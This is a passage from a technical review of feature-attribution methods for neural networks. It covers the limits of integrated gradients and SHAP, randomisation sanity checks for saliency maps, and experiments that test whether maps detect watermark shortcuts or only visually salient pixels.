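In the opening example, integrated gradients correctly gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, because moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. The method explains the difference from the baseline, which isn't what the user asked about. This is a sound defense of the method, but anyone who accepts it can't also claim that a high attribution tells people which feature to change.

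A user could also choose a baseline closer to the change they care about. With a baseline of 0.9, the attributions in the two models become 0.1 and −0.1, which have the right signs. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes something similar for medical models, using a realistic altered case as the baseline. It proves a bound on the attribution error that tightens as this baseline gets closer to the ideal one. In the one-feature example, however, the attribution is then just the difference between two outputs, which the user could get directly by running the model twice.

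Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, trace the problem to the axioms used to define attributions. They show that when a model is nearly linear, completeness, linearity, and the rule that an irrelevant feature gets zero force the attributions to be close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. They keep only linearity and build attributions up from very simple functions. One version gives each feature the average output when that feature keeps its value and all the others vary. This average has a definite meaning, but it doesn't measure how a small change in the input would affect the output.

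The plain gradient has no baseline, so the theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. In the opening example, the gradient of the second model is −1, which has the right sign. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can always be used to distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one if the change is small enough. But how small depends on the model, and can't be determined from the gradient. For example, the function $x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11.

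Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turned this weakness into a general result for tabular data. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be the models that agree with the observed prediction, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also agree with the explanation. An explanation is informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample $S$ of other inputs:

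$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at an input is uninformative, because the function can change direction immediately beyond that input. Limiting how fast the gradient changes makes it informative, but limiting only its size does not. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and becomes informative once their depth is limited. In the uninformative cases, collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

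This is partly a defence of attribution methods, since it blames their failures on the complexity of models and not on bad design. Günther and colleagues say that explanations remain useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. They judge an explanation by which models it rules out with certainty, which is a stricter standard than a person looking for bugs needs, because a good guess is enough for that work.

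### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question first, then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. To test whether a model uses a feature, one can try $n$ random values of the feature within a distance $\delta$ of its original value and conclude that it does if any of them changes the output. This test never gives a false positive, because a change in the output proves that the model uses the feature.

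The test can still miss a narrow response, so its sensitivity depends on how abruptly the model can change. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any feature, and the user cares about effects of at least $\varepsilon$. For $p$ features that vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues give a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

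Their example is a watermark of ten pixels, with $L = 1$, a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output. The expression in the inner brackets is then 0.4, and the number of runs rises quickly with the number of pixels:

| Pixels varied together | Chance that one run detects the effect | Runs for 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 224 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | about 22,000 |
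| 20 | 0.00000001 | about 210 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the strongest response lies well inside the range. If it occurs only when all ten pixels are near their upper limit, the same reasoning gives over 20 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that no general-purpose test can avoid this exponential growth.

A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. Covering the watermark and comparing the two outputs takes two runs, but the result applies only to that picture and that way of covering it. Günther and colleagues show that if a model can be arbitrarily complex, a single altered input with a different decision gives no information about the inputs around it. The nearest such input is more informative, because every closer input must get the original decision, but practical search programs don't guarantee that they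 have found the nearest one.

Direct tests therefore also need a limit on the model's complexity. But a limit on $L$ is enough for repeated queries to work, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues found that the same limit is not enough for complete and linear attributions. In the opening example, no slope is steeper than 3, and the attribution still fails.

### Unrealistic inputs

Covering a watermark, like deleting pixels, can change the output just because the new picture is unlike the training data. Testing a model on unrealistic inputs can also hide a feature's importance. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model with two features whose real values all lie on a ring. SHAP combines values from different examples, so it also runs the model at points off the ring. The researchers chose the model's outputs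 at those points so that the first feature had a SHAP value of zero for every real input, although the model depended on it.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data before calculating the SHAP values, so that the average includes the unrealistic combinations. They proved that, after this shuffling, a feature with a small average absolute SHAP value has little effect on the model's output. This result is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns what a user can infer from the attributions for one input. It shows that an attribution method can come with a guarantee if the question is specific enough. The remedy would be awkward for photographs, though, because shuffling every pixel separately turns them into noise.

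Even with realistic inputs, the result of a direct test could still be misread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help a model to cancel noise. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so changing the second reading changes the output. A direct test therefore marks the second reading as important, as do integrated gradients and SHAP. The model does use that reading, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that it was a symptom of disease.

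### No explanation for every purpose

A broader version of this view is that no explanation method can serve every task. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that eight common methods all fit a simple linear function to the model, but over different neighbourhoods. The plain gradient uses a vanishingly small area around the input, while integrated gradients uses the line from a zero baseline to the input. LIME, SHAP and methods that cover parts of the input switch features on and off. For the second model in the opening example, the best-fitting slope is 1 over the whole line but −1 at the input. An explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another, unless the model is simple enough for the explanation to reproduce. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation fall outside this framework.

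Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to summaries such as the mean and the median. The mean and median of people's incomes describe different things, so neither is the one true summary. Attribution methods are all said to show which features are important, yet they often disagree, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues recommend that developers state which questions a method can be used to answer. If a direct measure of a property already exists, as it does for several kinds of fairness, they would use it rather than try to infer the property from an explanation.

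In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the field. She describes a pattern in which researchers present a method in a simple setting, others devise tests that cast doubt on it, and the tests then turn out to disagree with one another. She finds this pattern in attribution maps for images, attention weights for text and explanations of graph neural networks. Three case histories cannot prove that a general method is impossible, but they do show that a good first demonstration is weak evidence that a method works.

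Correlated features cause problems even when the question is clear. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another an equally good model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be at once faithful to each model, stable across models and complete enough to order the two. Averaging over many models restores stability but leaves such features tied. Neighbouring pixels are often correlated, so a finding about one network, even from a direct test, may not hold after retraining.

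*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and asks researchers to report the assumptions with every map. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose requiring whoever provides an explanation to state what follows from it. In their hypothetical example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old a loan and advises her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, without knowing whether the advice still holds at 34. They wrote a card that answers such questions for a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, savings above 100 marks will be enough as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and housing does not affect the decision, but a change of job might. Guarantees like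 these are much easier to derive for a small decision tree than for an image classifier.

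## Does the map depend on what the model learned?

A map cannot explain a network if it would look the same for a different network. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, often produces pictures that look like attribution maps without using the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to find out which attribution methods are similarly insensitive to the network.

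### The 2018 tests

In one test, researchers made maps with a trained network, replaced some of its weights with random numbers to destroy what it had learned, and made new maps of the same pictures. In the main version, they started with the top layer, the one nearest the output, and worked down until every weight was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

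The other test changes what the network learns. The researchers shuffled the labels in two training sets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes, and trained networks until they fitted over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a map explains how a picture relates to its label, it should differ between such a network and one trained on the correct labels.

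To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used three measures:

- **Rank correlation** compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it both with the attributions' signs and with absolute values.
- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches.
- **HOG similarity** compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

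All of these were close to zero when they compared real maps with random noise.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed when the weights became random, and differed between networks trained on correct and shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same whichever layers the researchers randomised. Shuffling the labels did visibly change the guided backpropagation maps, but they still gave most of the digit a positive attribution. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map of one X-ray looked virtually the same with trained weights as with entirely random ones.

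Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity all reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the picture or by its difference from a baseline. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradients with random numbers, the picture's structure still dominated the result, especially for digits on a black background.

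Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of this resemblance to convolution itself. They analysed a network that applies one three-by-three filter and a ReLU, then adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the same ones are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, and it changes only near an edge. Even a plain gradient map can therefore show edges in a network that has learned nothing. The researchers could only suggest that something similar happens in deep networks.

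### Did Grad-CAM fail?

Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, failed here, though readers often mistake these results for a failure of Grad-CAM itself.

Grad-CAM did poorly on SSIM, which showed that its maps remained about as similar to the originals after randomisation as those of guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues still judged that Grad-CAM passed the test because they saw its maps change. Their evidence was therefore more mixed than their verdict suggests, though a later randomisation test on chest X-rays by Chapagai and colleagues supported that verdict.

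The plain gradient passed the 2018 paper's tests, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the paper as showing that most gradient-based methods can be seen as edge detectors. Chaszczewicz more accurately writes that only two of the tested methods fully passed.

The result for guided backpropagation also needs correcting because a bug in the original code kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*. The X-ray comparison randomised every layer, so it may have had the same problem. Guided backpropagation does depend on the early layers, but it largely ignores the later ones, which determine the class.

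### Why guided backpropagation ignores the later layers

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a network with random weights. They began with a network of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer.

A filter responds to a patch of the picture only if the weighted sum of the patch is positive. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond all lean towards the patch. If a filter $w$ has normally distributed weights with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, and $y$ is the patch, then

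$$\mathbb{E}\left[w \cdot \mathbb{1}_{w^\top y > 0}\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

So, on average, the responding filters add up to a copy of the patch. Backpropagation multiplies each responding filter by the weight that connects it to the class score. In a random network, half of these weights are negative, so the plain gradient is noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative ones, which leaves copies of the patch.

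Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0). The filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to it, while (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) do not. Suppose the network also has two copies of each responding filter, one connected to the class score with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. The copies cancel in the plain gradient, which is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with weight 1 and gives (2, 0), which is the patch multiplied by two. The same happens at every position and for every class.

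The copies are good because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimated that about 1,000 filters, each covering three by three colour pixels, are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole picture as input, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters.

Training makes the guided backpropagation map a more selective copy of the image. The filters learn to respond to patches with edges and other patterns, so plain background drops out of the map. The map keeps nearly the same patches for every class, although the missing background makes it appear to locate the object. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised the fully connected ones, the map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly until the network classified it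 as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same.

### A related fault in layer-wise relevance propagation

Sixt and colleagues found that many versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also ignore the later layers, for a different reason. A popular version passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l^+$ without negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

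$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_k^+ \approx c\,\gamma^\top$$

Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, which is always a multiple of $c$. The relevance arriving from later layers can therefore change the map's overall strength and sign, but not its pattern.

For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit keeps two thirds of its relevance and sends one third to the other. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.67, 0.33) after one layer and (0.502, 0.498) after five. Relevance that starts as (0, 1) becomes (0.498, 0.502) after five layers, so two classes with opposite starting patterns end up with almost the same map.

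Sixt and colleagues tested several such methods on 200 ImageNet pictures. Those with this fault produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random class. DeepLIFT did not have the fault because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. The basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network, did not have it either. They suggest that few people noticed the problem because most test pictures contain only one object. They also note that the fault may do little harm where local, low-level features are enough, as in some brain scans.

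*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than a score for each pixel. If so, the maps may still be informative, but users should not read them as attributions.

### Signs change the verdict on integrated gradients

The first reply, Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018), came before the full paper. It answered an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, argued that the result for their method came from how the workshop paper compared maps of handwritten digits.

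Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit picture are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to all of them, whatever the network. These shared zeros alone push the rank correlation between two networks' maps close to 1 when absolute values are compared. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gives 0.42, so the shared digit accounts for the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation was about zero even with the black pixels included.

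The full 2018 paper reported signed correlations too, so the two sides agree about the numbers but not about whether the explanation is the list of attributions or the picture a person sees. Adebayo and colleagues found that the digit's shape was still prominent when they used different colours for positive and negative values, and warned that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that visualisation needed more work. The attributions from integrated gradients therefore do depend on what the model learned, but a reader who looks only at the shape of the coloured area could still be misled.

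When Kokhlikyan and colleagues left out the multiplication by the picture, the SSIM between maps from the original and randomised Inception networks was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. For a text classifier, integrated gradients changed after randomisation with or without the multiplication, because the classifier represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up their attributions largely cancels the multiplication's effect.

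*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes another fix. The method compares the gradients of all the class scores and zeroes out pixels deemed irrelevant, which was enough for gradient times input and LRP to pass the checks.

### The verdict depends on the task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticised the choice of images in the 2018 tests. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so the correct map for a trained network shows the digit. A random network may preserve enough of the picture for its map to show the digit too. The two maps can then be similar even if the method is faithful. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they often have one object in the centre.

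They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's:

- A network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Pictures combined a digit with a rectangle, a circle or no added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- Two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, appeared together, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77%.

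Guided backpropagation passed in all three tasks. On the combined pictures, it marked the object that determined the label, while the map from a random network marked both objects.

This is compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation merely copies the picture, though it seems to contradict it. Yona and Greenfeld chose their tasks so that training would change the early layers, which guided backpropagation uses. If those layers learn to suppress baboons, the baboon disappears from the map. They compared the trained network with a completely random one, so they did not test whether the map responds to the later layers alone. They also relied on example maps and did not report similarity scores. Still, their experiments show that a failure on digits is not enough to reject a method for every task.

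### Noise scores well, and strong activations survive

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using randomisation tests to rank methods. They had noticed that guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on these tests but beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on deletion tests. Five of the six had helped invent LRP, but their two main arguments are mathematical, so readers can check them.

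One concerns SSIM. For matching patches of two maps $A$ and $B$, it includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Random noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score, although it explains nothing. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps whose patches have no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected value. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may come from their graininess.

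The other argument is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still produce strong activations in some parts of the picture and weak ones elsewhere. Suppose every activation in a strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in a weak group, and the next layer has random weights. When the strong group's total contribution to a unit is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

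$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{weak}}$ and $n_{\text{strong}}$ are the numbers of activations in each group. With groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6%. The regions with strong activations will probably go on dominating the output, and a faithful map should continue to mark them.

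Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map hardly changed either, which was the correct result in that case because the model's output was largely preserved.

These arguments undermine the assumption that a bigger change means a better method. But they don't fully vindicate guided backpropagation or the faulty versions of LRP, because Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for different classes in the same trained network, which involves no random weights. Some similarity is legitimate because two classes can share evidence, but nearly identical maps for randomly chosen classes are hard to justify.

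### Revised tests and conflicting measures

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revisions to the randomisation test. The smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each picture before comparing them, so that graininess raises a method's score less. It also randomises from the bottom layer up, which removes the strong activations at the start. Gradient methods did worse on this version, while guided backpropagation scored about the same as before.

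The efficient version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of a map $e$ into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi(e)$ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values spread over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights become random and the map becomes $\hat{e}$:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a random network behaves less predictably, so its map should be more complex. But a histogram doesn't record positions, so if the highlight moved from the dog to the cat and the map kept the same mix of values, the score would be zero.

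Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad in the efficient version, reversing the 2018 order. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked slightly below random attributions. No method was best across the four combinations of network and dataset. Every method's maps changed to some extent after randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues concluded that all the methods pass if the test is only whether the map depends on the weights.

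They also measured the reliability of the tests by checking whether the scores stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69, the smooth version 0.53 to 0.69, and the efficient version 0.55 to 0.74. The revisions are usually somewhat more reliable, but none is reliable enough to settle a close ranking.

Studies from 2026 show how much depends on the measure of similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared maps from its own method, SplitLRP. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer that produces its own map. In both cases one measure indicated almost no change and another a large one, as with the signed and absolute correlations for integrated gradients:

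| Maps | Measure that suggests little change | Measure that suggests a large change |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, digits | Absolute rank correlation, near 1 | Signed rank correlation, about 0 |
| SplitLRP, VGG16 | Rank correlation, about 1.00; HOG similarity, about 0.99 | SSIM, 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Built-in map, vision transformer | Cosine similarity, 0.963 | Overlap of the top 10% of patches, 0.109 (chance is 0.10) |

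Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers, is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the two-pixel maps (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) rank their pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.98. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and HOG similarity instead of SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

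### What a pass or a fail allows one to conclude

Passing the randomisation test shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that the map is faithful. A program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and coloured the pixels from its output would also pass. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to the weather model Aurora and found that the attributions collapsed once all the weights were random, but says that passing "does not by itself establish scientific validity". To find out whether a map marks the features a model uses, researchers need a case where they already know the answer, for example because they planted a watermark.

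When a method fails the test, that is a reason to look for the cause. The failure is strong evidence against the method if the class scores have changed, the correct map should have changed with them, and a known mechanism prevents the method's map from changing. Guided backpropagation and the versions of LRP that pass back only positive relevance meet these conditions when the question is why a network chose one class over another. The failure is weak evidence if the network still responds to the same regions, or if the object is the only thing in the picture.

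Neither result can be used to rank the methods. Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check, but they argue against using its similarity scores to choose between methods that pass, because those scores also depend on how grainy the maps are, the order of randomisation and the similarity measure.

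## Does the map mark what the model uses or what stands out in the image?

A copyright watermark is one of the best-known shortcuts that attribution maps have exposed. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. They recognised horses about equally well, but the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps for the Fisher vector classifier marked the lower left corner of some horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark at the bottom, which nobody had noticed when the collection became a standard test.

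When Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the watermark from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture a horse. These edits leave little doubt that the classifier relied on the watermark. The map alone would have been weaker evidence, because pale letters in a corner stand out, and a map that marks whatever stands out would highlight them even if the classifier ignored them. To find out whether a map marks what the model uses or what stands out, researchers have to compare maps from models that rely on a watermark with maps from models that don't.

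### Cats, dogs and a planted watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made this comparison with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a watermark to some of the pictures, a pale, translucent logo with text near the top that covered about 12% of the pixels. In one version of the data the watermark was informative, appearing on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it was uninformative, appearing on half of each. A third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

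They measured accuracy by the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture, where 0.5 is chance:

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

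The networks in the first row had learned a shortcut. They did best when the watermark predicted the label and lost 13 points when it no longer did. The networks in the second row did equally well on all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then made maps of every test picture with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a close relative), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, the method of Zeiler and Fergus. They took absolute values and calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

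$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average attribution of a watermark pixel}}{\text{average attribution of a pixel in the whole image}}$$

A value of 2 means that pixels in the watermarked area scored twice the average. Clark and colleagues compared four possible causes of a high value, each with its own prediction, and allowed for a mixture:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The watermark predicts the label | Much higher values after training with the informative watermark |
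| The network uses the watermark to cancel noise | Higher values after training with the uninformative watermark than after training without one |
| The watermark is new to the network | High values only after training without watermarks |
| The watermark is visually salient | High values whenever the picture has a watermark, whatever the training |

The results fitted the last prediction best. These are the average values for watermarked cat pictures (those for dogs were slightly lower):

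| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

For the same pictures without the watermark, every value was between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge detector gave 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark explained 45% (deconvolution) to 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

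The second figure is more damaging. Any method should react to a watermark when the network relies on it, so a large effect from the watermark's presence is partly legitimate. But users want to know whether the network relies on the watermark, and the maps were nearly useless for that. With integrated gradients, the average was 1.89 for networks that had learned the shortcut and 1.72 for networks that had no reason to learn it. The difference was statistically significant, so training had some influence, but nobody could detect it from a single map.

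The high values for networks trained without watermarks are easier to defend. These networks had never learned to ignore a pale logo, and their accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the test with the informative watermark. The watermark therefore affected their output, and a faithful map might well mark it. Clark and colleagues tested whether attributions reflect what is informative about the label, which is a stricter requirement than faithfulness.

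### Why bright pixels score highly

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and LRP-ε in a ReLU network both multiply by the pixel's value, which partly explains why their maps can mark what stands out in the image.

Suppose a network's score is the sum of two pixels with equal weights of 0.5, and the pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1:

$$S = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 = 0.45 + 0.05$$

The attributions are 0.45 and 0.05, so the bright pixel gets nine times as much as the dark one, although the network treats them identically. Now suppose the computer stores the same picture with the opposite code, in which 0 is white and 1 is black. The pixels become 0.1 and 0.9, and a network that computes the same score has to use negative weights:

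$$S = 1 - 0.5\,x'_1 - 0.5\,x'_2 = 1 - 0.05 - 0.45$$

The attributions are now −0.05 and −0.45. Their order by absolute value has reversed, although neither the picture nor the score has changed. The plain gradient is 0.5 in size for both pixels under either code.

Clark and colleagues ran this experiment on their cat and dog images. They inverted the colour code, trained new networks and got almost the same accuracies. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area, even in networks that had learned the shortcut. Integrated gradients gave the same result, except that the networks trained without watermarks showed no clear shift. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark higher values, as the edge detector did. Clark and colleagues concluded that raw brightness influenced most of the methods more than edges did, but that deconvolution and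 LRP-αβ were more sensitive to edges.

Integrated gradients can be defended against the charge of inconsistency because the inversion also changed the baseline. Zero means black under the ordinary code and white under the inverted one, so one map compares the image with a black picture and the other with a white one. Setting the baseline to 1 under the inverted code keeps it black, and the attributions in the two-pixel example return to 0.45 and 0.05. This defence doesn't help someone who takes the brighter patch to be the part of the picture that the network relies on more, and default settings encourage that reading.

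In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures instead of adding a watermark. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with each pixel stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version scored 0.97 when the pattern held and 0.64 when the changes no longer depended on the class, so they had learned to rely heavily on lightness.

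For a network like this, an unusually dark picture is as informative as an unusually light one, so a good method should give lightness more importance in both cases. Deconvolution did so slightly, and only for networks that had learned the shortcut. The other four methods gave lightness more importance in light pictures and less in dark ones, however the network was trained. Multiplying by the lightness value would have this effect in any network.

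This matters for procedures that use the size of attributions as a measurement. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, train a classifier to tell real photographs from the output of one image generator. They then rate the generator by combining the classifier's accuracy with the typical absolute value of its integrated gradients. The ratings agree fairly well with how often people mistake the generated pictures for real ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.96 on four datasets. But if absolute attributions grow with brightness, the ratings could partly depend on how bright the pictures are. A simple test would be to check whether the ratings hold when the colour code is inverted.

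### Suppressors

A watermark can also receive a high attribution because the network uses it as a suppressor, to cancel noise in other features. In the earlier example of two sensors, suppose the signal is 1 and the noise is 3. The readings are 4 and 3, and the model subtracts the second from the first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives attributions of 4 and −3. In absolute value, the second reading's attribution is three quarters as large as the first's, although the second reading on its own carries no information about the signal.

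Something similar can happen with a translucent watermark. Where it covers a dog's ear, it changes the ear's brightness. The parts of the watermark over plain background show how strong the change is, so a network can use them to correct for it. A watermark that is uninformative on its own could therefore be useful to a network, and a faithful map should mark it.

Clark and colleagues expected suppression to raise the watermark's relative importance in networks trained with the uninformative watermark, compared with networks that had never seen one. It was lower instead (1.72 against 2.44 for integrated gradients), so suppression was not the main cause of the high values in this experiment.

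Suppressors still limit the uses of a faithful map. Clark and colleagues' networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 whether or not the test pictures had watermarks. An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted and forced such a network to ignore it would gain nothing and might make it less accurate. The map looks the same for a network that has learned a shortcut, because both networks depend on the watermark. The engineer can tell them apart by comparing accuracy with and without the watermark. Clark and colleagues also recommend checking separately whether the feature is associated with the label in the data.

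### Marking where the evidence could have been

Plain gradient maps don't multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so the arithmetic above does not apply to them. They have a different fault, which Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) identified in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* using a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square with lines across it, which is the same for both labels. The digit is on top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

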